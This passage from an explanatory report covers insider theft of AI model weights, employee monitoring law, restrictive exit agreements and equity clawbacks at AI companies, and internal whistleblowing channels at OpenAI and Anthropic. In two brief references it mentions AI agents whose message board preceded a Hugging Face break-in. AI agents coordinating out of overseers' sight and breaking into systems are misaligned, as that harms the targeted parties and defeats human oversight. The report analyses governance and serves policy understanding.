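On September 2, the US District Court for the Northern District of California ordered Li to surrender his devices and accounts for up to two weeks (*Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order*, 2025). It also barred him from any work on generative AI at OpenAI or another competitor until xAI had confirmed that its files were deleted. Judge Rita Lin left open whether the constitutional right against self-incrimination allowed him to refuse parts of the order. The FBI was investigating him, according to Beck Reed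 Riden's *Sarah Tishler quoted in Ars Technica article about xAI v. OpenAI lawsuit*, so anything he handed over in the civil case could help prosecutors.

There appears to be no final judgment on xAI's claims against Li, and no criminal charge. xAI also sued OpenAI, but Judge Lin permanently dismissed that case in June 2026. According to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal secrets or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have done so. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) quotes her concern that a different ruling could make employers liable whenever they "inquire about a candidate's past work". OpenAI says Li never worked for it. xAI therefore has little prospect of compensation from a rival, and its best chance of preventing the loss was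 to stop the transfer.

### How much an alarm proves

After cases like these, a company will want its software to flag more people. Suppose a company has 4,000 employees, four of whom are thieves, and its software flags 90% of thieves and 1% of everyone else. On average, it will flag 3.6 thieves (0.9 × 4) and about 40 innocent people (0.01 × 3,996), so roughly one in 12 of the people it flags will be a thief.

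The result depends heavily on the false alarm rate, on how many thieves there are and on whether anyone checks the alarms:

| Situation | Thieves flagged | Innocent people flagged | Chance that a flagged person is a thief |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 3.6 | 40 | 8% |
| Only one thief in the company | 0.9 | 40 | 2% |
| False alarms cut from 1% to 0.1% | 3.6 | 4 | 47% |
| A second, independent check, equally accurate, on everyone flagged | 3.2 | 0.4 | 89% |

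An alarm is therefore enough reason to investigate someone, but not to fire them. At-will employment would usually allow a company to fire all 44 people flagged, but it would be wrong about 40 of them. It could reasonably suspend a flagged person's access to the weights for a few days, because that does little harm to an innocent employee and a stolen copy cannot be recovered.

The second check helps this much only if it measures something different from the first. An alarm for copying many files and another for copying them at midnight will often go off for the same person, who may be facing a deadline. A better second check is whether the files went to anyone outside the company, or whether the employee has an undisclosed business. Ding's start-up was far stronger evidence than his uploads, which he could explain away. Decoys are useful for a similar reason, because few people open one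 by accident, although a safety researcher might open one out of curiosity.

If the company ran the software every month and the false alarms fell on employees at random each time, it would flag about 450 innocent people over a year, more than a tenth of its staff. In practice, the software would probably flag the same people repeatedly because their work requires unusual access. These would include many safety researchers, who read files from several teams and look for things that went wrong.

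### What the controls cost research and safety

AI researchers improve models partly by borrowing each other's ideas, and need-to-know rules make this harder. Thiergart argued that the extreme separation of information typical of US government security programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much. A company under commercial pressure will tend to relax such rules where they slow down its products, but it has less reason to do so where they slow down a safety team, because the harm is harder to see.

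Separation can also hide a danger from people who would recognise it. OpenAI failed to pass on its team's early sighting of the agents' message board. Nobody has blamed access rules for this, and better access alone might not have prevented it. But keeping each incident record within one team would make such failures more likely, because a pattern often becomes visible only when someone reads several records together.

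The best compromise is to strictly limit who can copy model weights but let more staff read incident reports, without the details that would help an attacker. Each additional reader could leak a report, but a leaked report usually does less damage than stolen weights, and it may even benefit the public if it reveals a danger that the company has concealed.

Monitoring has a different drawback, because an employee preparing a lawful report can look very much like a thief. She may open files outside her current project, save copies in case someone deletes the originals, search for a lawyer, and hide what she is doing from her manager, who might be the subject of the report. If investigators question her, she may well say she wanted evidence of her work, which is the explanation Ding gave.

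A company can't exempt everyone who claims to be a whistleblower from monitoring, because thieves would make the same claim, but it can limit who learns about an alarm. A security team that does not report to the manager concerned can check where any files went before anyone reads the employee's messages. The company can also require a second person to approve any search of a named employee's mail, and it can log these searches so that there is a record if a manager uses one to look for a critic.

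The occasional integrity tests that RAND suggests need particular care. In such a test, a company might have someone pretend to work for a rival and offer an engineer money for secrets. If it also had people pose as journalists or regulators, employees could reasonably suspect that a real journalist or regulator was part of a test, and would keep quiet.

### What US employers may monitor

US law gives private employers broad freedom to monitor their own systems. The federal Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 restricts intercepting messages and accessing stored ones, but it makes exceptions for consent and for the provider of the messaging system. Most employers obtain consent through a computer policy that staff accept when they join. A company can therefore usually read what employees write on its email and chat systems.

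An employer has much less right to enter an employee's private accounts, even from a company computer. In 2008, a federal court in New York held that a fitness business had broken the law by using login details saved on its computer to open a former employee's personal email. A company in Google's or xAI's position can examine its own record of a transfer, but it needs the owner's permission or a court order to look inside the private account that received the files.

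New York, Connecticut and Delaware require employers to tell staff about electronic monitoring. In New York, employers who monitor email, calls or internet use must notify new employees in writing and get them to acknowledge it. In California, large employers must tell staff what personal information they collect, and employees can ask to see it. California's constitutional right to privacy also applies to private companies, and recording a confidential conversation there generally requires everyone's consent. These rules make secret surveillance harder, but they rarely prevent a company from monitoring work accounts openly.

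The federal National Labor Relations Act also bars employers from spying on staff who are organising together over pay or working conditions, though it does not cover managers and supervisors. A company can break the law by how it uses information it gathered lawfully. For example, it may not punish someone because a log reveals that they made a protected disclosure.

British and European rules are stricter, which matters for London-based Google DeepMind. Under UK data protection law, an employer needs a legal basis for monitoring staff, must normally tell them about it, and may not collect more data than it needs. In a 2017 case against Romania, the European Court of Human Rights ruled for a worker whose employer had read his private messages without first telling him how far its monitoring went. Employers may still monitor staff covertly in exceptional cases, such as when they suspect a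 crime.

Employees who use company systems to get legal advice about a report risk losing the confidentiality of those messages. In 2011, a California appeals court held that a woman's emails to her lawyer were not confidential because she had sent them from a work account that her employer had warned it might monitor. New Jersey's highest court had ruled for an employee in 2010, but she had used a personal, password-protected account on her work laptop. An employee who uses her own phone and her own account avoids this risk.

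## Pay, confidentiality and exit agreements

A company relies on contracts and on the shares it has given an engineer to influence what she does with the secrets she remembers, even after she leaves. Contracts that are too broad also stop her from criticising the company or reporting a danger.

### What staff sign

Staff normally sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) when they join, promising not to reveal the company's confidential information or use it for anyone else, even after they leave. If they break the agreement, the company can sue for damages or ask a court to stop further disclosure. An NDA also helps a company show that it took reasonable measures to protect a trade secret. Linwei Ding's lawyers argued that Google had not taken such measures. Problems usually arise from how an NDA defines confidential information. "Any non-public information about the company's business" covers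 the model weights, but also a failed safety test and the fact that managers ignored it.

An invention assignment gives the employer ownership of what its staff create. Without one, a researcher could leave and claim that a training method was hers. California doesn't let employers claim an invention that an employee develops entirely on her own time, without the company's equipment or trade secrets, unless it relates to the company's business or research or results from her work there. That exception covers a lot at a company that wants its AI to do almost everything, because very little is unrelated to its business. If a safety researcher writes a tool at home for detecting deception in models, the company probably owns it and can decide whether anyone else may use it.

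A non-disparagement agreement goes further than an NDA because it bans criticism even when the critic relies only on public facts. Companies usually ask for one when someone leaves, in return for severance pay. They want to prevent a former employee from giving a one-sided account that they can't answer without revealing confidential information. But defamation law already lets a company sue over damaging false statements of fact, so a non-disparagement agreement mostly adds protection from opinions and true statements. It doesn't protect any secrets that a decent NDA wouldn't cover.

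### Leaving for a rival in California and in London

A non-compete agreement bars a former employee from working for a competitor, or starting one, for a set period. California has voided nearly all of them since 1872. Since 2024, it has applied this rule even to contracts signed in other states and has let employees sue an employer who tries to impose a non-compete. California courts also refuse to keep someone out of a new job merely because she will inevitably draw on what she knows.

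A company there has to show that somebody actually took or used a secret, or was about to, and it can't infer this just from several employees leaving at once. In February 2026, Judge Rita Lin dismissed an earlier version of xAI's case against OpenAI, and four months later she ended the case for good. In the February ruling, she wrote that xAI had pointed to no misconduct by OpenAI, only to eight employees who left xAI for OpenAI at around the same time, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026).

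English courts will enforce a non-compete if it goes no further than reasonably necessary to protect a legitimate interest, such as trade secrets. In 2025, former employees of Google DeepMind said the company was holding some of its UK researchers to non-competes of six months or a year, on full pay. Google said it used such terms selectively. That November, the UK government began consulting on whether to limit or ban non-competes.

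British companies can get a similar effect from a long notice period. During "garden leave", the employee keeps her salary but does no work and loses access to the company's systems. She can't join a rival because she is still employed. Most American staff can resign and leave the same day.

Paying departing researchers to wait before joining a rival suits AI secrets rather well. A method a researcher knows may lose much of its value within a year, as rivals discover it or find something better, and she keeps her income in the meantime. But a year is a long time to be away from a field that changes every month, which gives her a reason not to resign over a safety dispute. In California, she could move straight to a company whose practices she preferred. Daniel Ziegler and William Saunders, two former OpenAI researchers who publicly criticised the industry's secrecy, now work at Anthropic,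 according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, a non-profit that supports whistleblowers at AI companies.

### Shares that are hard to sell

A Californian company can't make departing staff wait, but it can make leaving expensive. AI companies pay much of their staff's compensation in equity, which vests over several years. Under a common schedule, a researcher with a $4 million grant would earn a quarter of it after one year and the rest monthly over the next three. If she leaves after two years, she keeps $2 million and gives up the rest. The unvested equity is a legitimate incentive to stay. Vested equity is different because she has already done the work for it.

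Even vested shares are hard to sell while the company is private, because no stock exchange lists them and the owner usually needs the company's permission. The company occasionally organises a sale, known as a tender offer, in which investors or the company itself buy shares from staff at a set price. Wilson (2026) reports in *AI liquidity*, citing The Information, that early employees and investors at OpenAI and Anthropic sold an estimated $14 billion in shares over five years. OpenAI held at least eight sales, which brought its employees more than $9 billion. Wilson adds that staff at private companies may owe tax on their shares before they can sell any, so missing a sale can leave them without the cash to pay it.

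This gives power to whoever decides who may take part. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) call equity in this industry "both the paycheck and the leash" in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. They are not neutral, since Koch founded AIWI, but they describe the mechanism correctly. A stock market listing would weaken this power, because former staff could sell their shares to anyone once the usual initial ban on sales had expired. OpenAI filed draft paperwork for a listing in June 2026, although it was also planning another share sale of its own.

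### OpenAI's exit papers

Until May 2024, OpenAI used its control over equity to silence departing employees. It gave them a general release, in which they gave up legal claims against the company, and a non-disparagement agreement. According to Kelsey Piper's report in Vox, quoted by Futurism, the agreement banned criticism of the company for life, and even admitting that the agreement existed would break it. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) notes that the ban covered criticism based on publicly known facts. Employees who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later acknowledged that this threat had been in the company's documents since 2019.

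OpenAI's rules allowed 60 days to sign the release, but it sent at least two people papers that expired after seven. When one of them asked for another week, a company representative replied that the agreement required a signature within seven days. OpenAI warned a former employee who had refused the first version and hired a lawyer that it would shut him out of future share sales unless he signed. OpenAI could then truthfully say that it had taken nobody's equity, even though he might never be able to sell his units (OpenAI's equivalent of shares).

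Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance and forecasting at OpenAI for two years, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign the exit agreement. On May 11, he wrote on the web forum LessWrong that the equity he was giving up made up about 85% of his family's net worth. News outlets valued the equity at $1.7 million to $2 million. AIWI quotes him as wanting to "retain my ability to criticize the company in the future", though he wasn't yet sure what he would say. The confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining still applied, so he was not free to reveal OpenAI's secrets.

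Vox published Piper's first report on May 17, and OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours. The next day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised. He wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that he hadn't known about the provision.

Vox then published documents that made it harder to believe that Altman hadn't known about the terms. He had signed the April 2023 incorporation papers of the company that handled staff equity. The papers let OpenAI cancel the units of anyone who didn't sign a release, reduce a dismissed employee's vested units to zero, and decide who could take part in share sales. Chief executives do sign long legal documents without studying every clause. But Kwon, who told staff that the team had caught the problem only about a month earlier, had signed an exit letter that stated the threat in plain language.

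NBC Los Angeles (2024) reported that on May 23, OpenAI told former employees it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", whether or not they had signed an exit agreement. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) says the company dropped non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit agreements and released most former staff from theirs, except where both sides had promised not to criticise each other. AIWI cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed the restrictive agreements, five of whom have said publicly that OpenAI released them.

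Anthropic, like OpenAI, had used non-disparagement terms in severance agreements. In July 2024, after questions about these agreements, its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had been removing the terms since June 1. He said that it would not enforce the old ones and that people who had signed them were free to say they had.

### What a 10% risk costs

OpenAI says it never cancelled anyone's units, yet almost everyone signed. Signing was a sensible response to the threat. If a former employee thinks speaking out carries a 10% chance of losing $2 million, her expected cost is $200,000.

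The 10% chance of losing the money can already account for the chance that a court would side with her. Suppose there is a 25% chance that the company would carry out its threat, and a 60% chance that a judge would then void the clause. Her chance of losing the money would be 0.25 × 0.4, or 10%. If the court case would cost her $300,000 in legal fees that she couldn't recover, the 25% chance of having to fight it adds $75,000 to her expected loss.

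The expected cost also understates the pressure on someone who has most of her wealth at stake. Suppose the $2 million is 85% of her family's wealth, the same share as Kokotajlo's equity. The family then has about $2.35 million and would have about $350,000 left if it lost the $2 million. Economists often assume that losing half of one's wealth hurts a rich person as much as a poor one. On that assumption, a 10% risk of losing 85% of the family's wealth is as bad as a certain loss of 1 − 0.15^0.1, or about 17%, of it. That is roughly $400,000, twice the expected cost.

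Including the clause costs the company almost nothing, and if everybody signs, no judge examines it. OpenAI's clause might well have failed in court, because a contract normally binds people only if each side gives something, and OpenAI was offering people equity they had already earned. OpenAI could have answered that its incorporation papers made the equity conditional. Bullock and Arnold think that a lawsuit against a genuine whistleblower might not have succeeded, but that the prospect of one could still keep people quiet. They also point out that OpenAI's retreat didn't change the law, so any other AI company could propose similar terms. Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to define equity clawbacks explicitly as unlawful retaliation.

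### What the law forbids

In July 2024, the episode reached the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets. A lawyer for one or more anonymous whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's agreements had barred staff from reporting securities law violations to the agency and made them give up any reward for doing so, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024). Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs* (2024) reports that the whistleblowers asked the SEC to fine OpenAI for each improper agreement. Senator Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman that the agreements might be stifling legally protected disclosures. OpenAI said that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures. The SEC has not announced any action on the complaint.

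The complaint relied on the SEC's Rule 21F-17, which since 2011 has forbidden anyone to impede a person from contacting the agency about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC doesn't have to show that the agreement silenced anyone. In its first such case, in 2015, the engineering company KBR paid $130,000 over a form that threatened to fire staff for discussing internal investigations without permission, although the SEC knew of nobody the form had kept from contacting it.

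Private companies have to obey the rule too. In 2023, Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, paid $225,000 because its exit agreements had made staff give up whistleblower rewards. J.P. Morgan Securities paid the largest penalty, $18 million, over agreements with its clients. Even that would be trivial for OpenAI. The rule protects only reports to the SEC about securities violations. It would cover an employee who believes that her company misled investors about a safety test, but probably not one who objects to a reckless risk that her company disclosed to investors.

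The whistleblowers' law firm also cited the Defend Trade Secrets Act, according to Whistleblower Network News. This 2016 law gives employees and contractors immunity from trade secret liability if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. They may also include the secret in a court filing made under seal. Employers must give notice of this immunity in any contract with them that covers confidential information, or refer in the contract to a policy that gives the notice. An employer that omits the notice can still sue the employee for theft of trade secrets, but cannot recover legal fees or the extra damages that federal law allows for wilful theft.

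The immunity doesn't cover disclosures to journalists or outside evaluators, and it doesn't excuse breaking into files. Since it applies only to suspected violations of law, it doesn't help an employee who reports a danger that no law forbids. It also protects only against claims under trade secret law, so a company might still try to sue the employee for breach of contract.

Since 2022, California's Silenced No More Act has barred employers from using exit agreements to stop people from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace. Any non-disparagement clause must state that the employee may still disclose such acts. The employer must also tell her that she may consult a lawyer and give her at least five business days to do so. OpenAI's seven-day deadline barely met that minimum. Like the federal immunity, the act does not protect people who disclose lawful dangers, and many AI dangers are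 lawful. SB 53, California's newer law on frontier AI, partly fills this gap by banning contract terms that stop certain staff from reporting catastrophic risks.

McLaren Macomb, a Michigan hospital, offered severance pay to 11 workers it was laying off if they kept the terms secret and said nothing that could harm its image. In 2023, the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces workers' right to organise, ruled that merely offering the agreement was illegal because it asked workers to give up their right to discuss their working conditions.

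The *McLaren Macomb* decision is now a weaker precedent. In 2024, a federal appeals court upheld the order against the hospital without endorsing the Board's broader reasoning, and in February 2025, the Board's acting general counsel withdrew guidance based on a broad interpretation of the decision. As of December 2025, when the Board regained enough members to decide cases, it had not overturned the decision, but anyone drafting an exit agreement would need to check whether it has done so since. Even if interpreted broadly, the decision would not cover supervisors, and it would protect complaints about working conditions better than warnings about what a model could do to the public.

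### What the government's auditors found

In *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined how such agreements affect reports to the government. GAO interviewed officials at four federal agencies and people at six organisations that help whistleblowers or advise on handling disclosures, and reviewed the agencies' documents and data. It selected the agencies and organisations by judgement, so they don't represent all agencies or employers.

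Most of the six organisations said that vague or overly restrictive NDAs discourage reports. They explained that an NDA can do this even if no court would enforce it, because the people who signed it may not know that. Finding out means paying a lawyer, which two of the specialists named as another deterrent.

Officials at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which pursues companies for deceiving consumers, had seen some people refuse to talk to them, or tell them less, because of an NDA. Others had talked only after notifying the company under investigation, which gave it time to prepare its answers.

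GAO did not survey employees, so it cannot tell how many reports NDAs prevented, and none of its evidence is specific to AI. Several of the organisations exist to help whistleblowers. The FTC officials' account is the strongest part of the study because they described investigations that NDAs had hindered.

The study also shows that enforcement is uneven. In fiscal year 2024, the SEC took a record 11 actions against people and companies for impeding whistleblowers. It can fine an employer but can't give a dismissed employee her job back. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which handles retaliation complaints under more than 20 federal laws, refuses to close a case if the settlement would stop the worker from talking to the government. The FTC regards contract terms that impede its investigations as unenforceable, but it can't protect people from retaliation for contacting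 it. An employee therefore takes a bigger risk in telling the FTC that her company is lying to customers about a model's safety than in telling the SEC that the company is lying to investors.

### Drafting an agreement that protects only secrets

A company can protect its secrets without most of the terms that caused this trouble.

| Subject | A term that silences staff | A term that protects secrets |
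|---|---|---|
| Confidential information | Everything about the company that isn't public | Model weights, unpublished methods, security designs, customer data, unreleased plans, and details that would help someone misuse a model |
| Reports to government | Only with the company's consent, or after telling it | No consent or notice needed, whether or not the danger breaks a law; the employee keeps any reward |
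| Criticism | Banned for life | Allowed, as long as it reveals none of the listed secrets |
| Vested equity | The company may cancel it | It belongs to the employee |
| Share sales | The company chooses who may sell | Former staff and critics sell on the same terms as everyone else |
| Time to sign | Seven days | Several weeks, with freedom to show the papers to a lawyer |
| The agreement itself | Secret | The employee may publish it |

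Few companies have publicly promised even the exception for reports of safety problems. The non-profit Future of Life Institute grades AI companies in its AI Safety Index. In the January 2026 edition, according to AIWI, only Anthropic got full marks on this point, because it has said outright that its contracts don't stop staff from reporting such problems. OpenAI and Google got 7 out of 10, while Meta, xAI and three Chinese developers got zero.

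The list of secrets is the hardest part to write, because some safety findings belong on it and others don't. A company could let staff submit drafts before publication and give itself two weeks to remove anything on the list. Without a deadline, it could block publication by never finishing the review. If it could also remove whatever embarrassed it, the review would suppress criticism as a non-disparagement agreement does.

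Companies may object that unconditional equity removes a useful deterrent to theft. Someone who copies a model's weights probably shouldn't keep $2 million in shares. A company can deal with this by reserving the right to cancel equity if a court finds that the person stole its secrets. A thief would still have a lot to lose, but the company couldn't cancel a critic's equity just because it believed she had stolen something.

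## Running an internal channel for safety concerns

A well-drafted agreement leaves an employee free to report a danger, but whether the company acts on her report depends on its internal channel, the procedure for receiving and investigating staff concerns.

Suppose a researcher discovers that her company changed a model after its last test for bioweapons knowledge and released it without retesting, although the company's published safety rules call for a retest. She tells her manager, who says the change was too small to matter. What happens to her concern after that depends on the company she works for.

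### At OpenAI

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (January 12, 2026) provides two reporting routes. The first is for misconduct, which includes breaking the law or company rules. The second is for AI safety concerns, meaning any good-faith worry that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, third parties or society. Contractors and interns can use both.

The missing test could count as either a safety concern or misconduct. OpenAI lists failure to comply with its Preparedness Framework, its published rules for handling severe risks from its models, as an example of a safety concern. But it counts an intentional breach of its safety policies as misconduct. The researcher may know that nobody ran the test without knowing whether somebody skipped it on purpose.

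The choice of route matters because only the misconduct route has a timetable. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days. It checks for conflicts of interest, then gives a credible allegation to an investigation team, typically from Compliance, Employee Relations, Security Legal or Security. The investigator gathers documents, interviews the people involved and tries to determine whether anyone broke a law or policy. The investigator then agrees on the outcome with HR and the appropriate manager. Barring extenuating circumstances, the reporter gets an update within 30 days. For some complaints, including harassment and retaliation, OpenAI may contact the reporter again 30 to 45 days after the case closes to ask about any retaliation.

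The safety route has none of these deadlines. The Compliance team and subject matter experts ask whether "the right decision makers" have made, or are making, the decision with enough information. If so, the review can end. If not, Compliance may take the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says this process is not a formal investigation. In the example, the review might close after finding that an executive knew about the missing test and accepted the risk. A misconduct investigator would have to ask whether the executive was allowed to accept it.

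The lighter process suits many concerns. Researchers often disagree in good faith about whether a safeguard is strong enough, and a formal investigation would treat one side as suspects. The lighter process should also suit cases like the one before the Hugging Face break-in, when a team saw the agents' message board but word of it didn't reach the right leaders. The policy had been in force for more than four months when the team saw the board, so having a suitable process was evidently not enough.

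The researcher can report anonymously through the Integrity Line, a hotline OpenAI opened in April 2024. OpenAI says it has no access to the metadata that would identify her, and it can ask her questions through the line. But if only four people knew about the missing test, the contents of the report may reveal who she is.

If she keeps copies of the test records at home, she could face a misconduct case herself. OpenAI's examples of misconduct include taking documents outside its IT system, unless the law protects this, and disclosing confidential information to third parties. She may go to a government authority at any time without telling OpenAI. But OpenAI (2026) wrote when it published the policy that revealing trade secrets remains forbidden except in a protected disclosure, so the policy gives her no general permission to consult a journalist or an outside evaluator.

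### At Anthropic

Anthropic's policy covers suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its public commitments on assessing and managing its models' risks. Anthropic published a version in December 2025, and the latest dates from February 2026.

The February version separates informal contact from a formal report. The researcher could first ask informally whether the RSP required a second test, since there may be an explanation she hasn't heard. If she wants an investigation and a record of it, a formal report is the safer choice. She can make one anonymously through a hotline, and the board receives quarterly updates.

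According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), the hotline in the December version used software from an outside company, NAVEX, and sent reports to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was then Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders. Reports about Kaplan's conduct went to the company's president.

This sends the report to someone who understands the tests. However, the Responsible Scaling Officer's job is to make sure Anthropic follows the RSP, so any serious breach is partly his own failure, even if the report doesn't mention him. The president is also an executive, so neither recipient is independent of management.

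The policy has some advantages over OpenAI's. AIWI noted that it seemed to let research partners and evaluation organisations use the channel, and that Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to commit publicly to monitoring and reviewing its own system.

The main weakness of Anthropic's channel is that staff can use it only to report breaches of the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which Anthropic can rewrite. The policy had reached version 3.4 by July 8. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) criticised version 3.0 for retreating from earlier commitments to pause development. An employee who thinks the company should stop training a model might once have been able to report a breach of those commitments, but may now have no breach to report.

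For other concerns, Anthropic's *voluntary commitments* page lists an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services and a forum for suggesting safety improvements. When AIWI wrote, Anthropic handled other kinds of misconduct under unpublished policies. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have issued a reporting policy newer than these versions.

### What other developers have published

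Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published much less as of November 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). Google's public code of conduct lists places to take a concern and forbids retaliation, but its detailed policies are internal. Meta's hotline is public, but outsiders could not find the "Whistleblower and Complaint Policy" that its code mentions. xAI had published no policy, but it said its staff were protected if they told government agencies about "imminent threats to public safety".

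In a survey by the Future of Life Institute, xAI said that its internal policy explicitly covered violations of law. It did not tick the options for breaches of its own safety framework, for safety concerns that break no specific policy, or for pressure to suppress a concern. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google ticked all three.

Since July 2025, AIWI has been trying to get these documents published through its Publish Your Policies campaign, which has more than 35 signatories, including former AI company employees and academics. The campaign's open call, *AI Companies*, asks every developer to reach at least "Level 1", which means publishing the whole policy, including who may report, who investigates and how long it takes. "Level 2" means publishing results, such as the number of reports, the share that were anonymous and how many reporters later left the company. In January 2026, AIWI still counted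 Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI among companies that had not published their policies.

Companies have little reason to refuse Level 1, because a reporting procedure contains no trade secrets. Level 2 is harder for them because a small company that publishes "one report, upheld" may identify the reporter to her colleagues. Journalists may also treat a high number of reports as a scandal, when it could mean that staff trust the channel. Even so, AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% published statistics about their cases.

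Publication would also help employees understand their own company's channel. AIWI, a whistleblower charity, interviewed current and former staff of frontier AI companies and found that a large share didn't know or understand theirs. One wrote that it felt uncomfortable even to ask. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences" from using the channel, rather than dismissal. People who talk to a whistleblower charity are probably more worried than their colleagues, so the interviews don't show how common these fears are.

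### What California requires

Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large frontier developers to run an internal channel. These are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identified OpenAI as the only publicly known example that month, though other companies have probably met the definition since then by training newer models.

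The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), guarantees the channel only to "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They must be able to report anonymously a breach of the law's transparency rules or a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

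| | SB 53's minimum | OpenAI's policy | Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Covered employees | Everyone who works for OpenAI, including contractors | Employees and board members, and apparently research partners |
| About what | Catastrophic danger, or a breach of the transparency rules | Any safety concern or misconduct | Suspected breaches of the RSP |
| Anonymous reports | Required | Yes | Yes |
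| What leaders hear | Officers and directors see reports and responses every quarter | Senior leaders or a board committee hear of a safety concern "as appropriate" | The board gets quarterly updates |
| A report about a leader | The company need not share it with the accused leader | A check for conflicts of interest on the misconduct route, but no separate path | In the December version, a report about the Responsible Scaling Officer went to the president |

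Anthropic's policy covers a narrower range of concerns than the law does, since a model could pose a catastrophic danger without any breach of the RSP. Anthropic would need another anonymous channel for reports of dangers that involve no breach.

OpenAI's policy covers more people and more subjects than the law requires, but its safety route promises fewer updates. SB 53 entitles a person who reports a concern to a monthly update on the status of the company's "investigation" and on what the company has done. OpenAI promises only to tell the person when its review is over, and says the review is not a formal investigation. A court might decide that a review by experts counts as an investigation. OpenAI could remove the doubt by adding monthly updates to the safety route and calling the review an investigation whenever a report falls under SB 53.

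To avoid this problem, the researcher should label her report as misconduct and mention SB 53. SB 53 also requires a large developer to follow the safety framework it publishes. If the missing test is part of that framework, skipping it may break California law whether or not anyone meant to, and OpenAI's definition of misconduct includes breaking the law.

The law requires a "reasonable" process but does not say who should run it, so the Institute for Law & AI worries that a company could hand the channel to its lawyers or to an executive who might be the subject of a report. The law also does not explicitly forbid a company from trying to identify who sent an anonymous report, which is easier when fewer people may use the channel. Good faith is enough to use the channel, but the law protects people from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause to believe what they report.

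### How outsiders rate the channels

AIWI worked with whistleblowing scholars and lawyers to review OpenAI's three-page 2024 policy, and gave the company 13 recommendations. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found that the new version significantly or partially met eight of them, including three of the five that AIWI considered critical. AIWI called it the most comprehensive policy that any frontier AI company had published. It credited OpenAI with giving Compliance the central role in a process that had heavily involved the legal team, and with creating a separate category for safety concerns.

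AIWI gave too much credit for the third critical improvement, the set of deadlines. The two-day acknowledgement, the 30-day update and the retaliation check are all part of the misconduct route, and AIWI didn't mention that the safety route lacks them.

AIWI listed many remaining gaps. The policy doesn't establish whether staff could enforce the promise of no retaliation in court, beyond the protection they have by law. It has no appeal for a reporter who disagrees with the outcome, and no way for her to go straight to the board's safety committee. It also doesn't make clear how independent Compliance is from executives. Only in the appendix for EU staff does OpenAI promise not to reveal a reporter's identity without her explicit consent, unless the law requires it. OpenAI promises a researcher in San Francisco that it will share her name on a "strict need-to-know basis".

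AIWI also noted that OpenAI had left several of SB 53's duties out of its policy, including the monthly updates, the quarterly reports to officers and directors, and the notice to staff about their rights. This criticism is weaker, because the law requires OpenAI to do these things but not to include them in its policy. AIWI accepted that OpenAI may do them anyway, but employees who read only the policy won't know to expect them.

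The Future of Life Institute's ratings compare more companies. The quality scores below, out of 10, come from its *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025). The grades come from its July 2026 index and cover governance and accountability, a category in which three of the four indicators concern whistleblowing.

| Company | Policy quality, November 2025 | Governance grade, July 2026 |
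|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4.7 | B |
| OpenAI | 4.8 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 4.9 | C− |
| Meta | 2.2 | D+ |
| xAI | 1.0 | F |

The quality scores predate both Anthropic's publication and OpenAI's revision. They also depend partly on what companies reported about themselves, which may be why Google scored highest without publishing a full policy. AIWI cites an evaluation of more than 70 companies' systems in the Netherlands that put Google among the bottom three. The scores do separate the top three companies from Meta and xAI, but the differences of a tenth of a point among the top three are too small to be meaningful.

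A company can also have a good policy and a bad record. In July, the Future of Life Institute called Meta's policy scores "reasonable" but said the company undermined them by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. The institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) found no new public case of retaliation at OpenAI in the months before November 2025. After the dismissals of autumn 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni told the board's safety committee in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that former colleagues had become afraid to speak.

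### Whether to report internally or see a lawyer first

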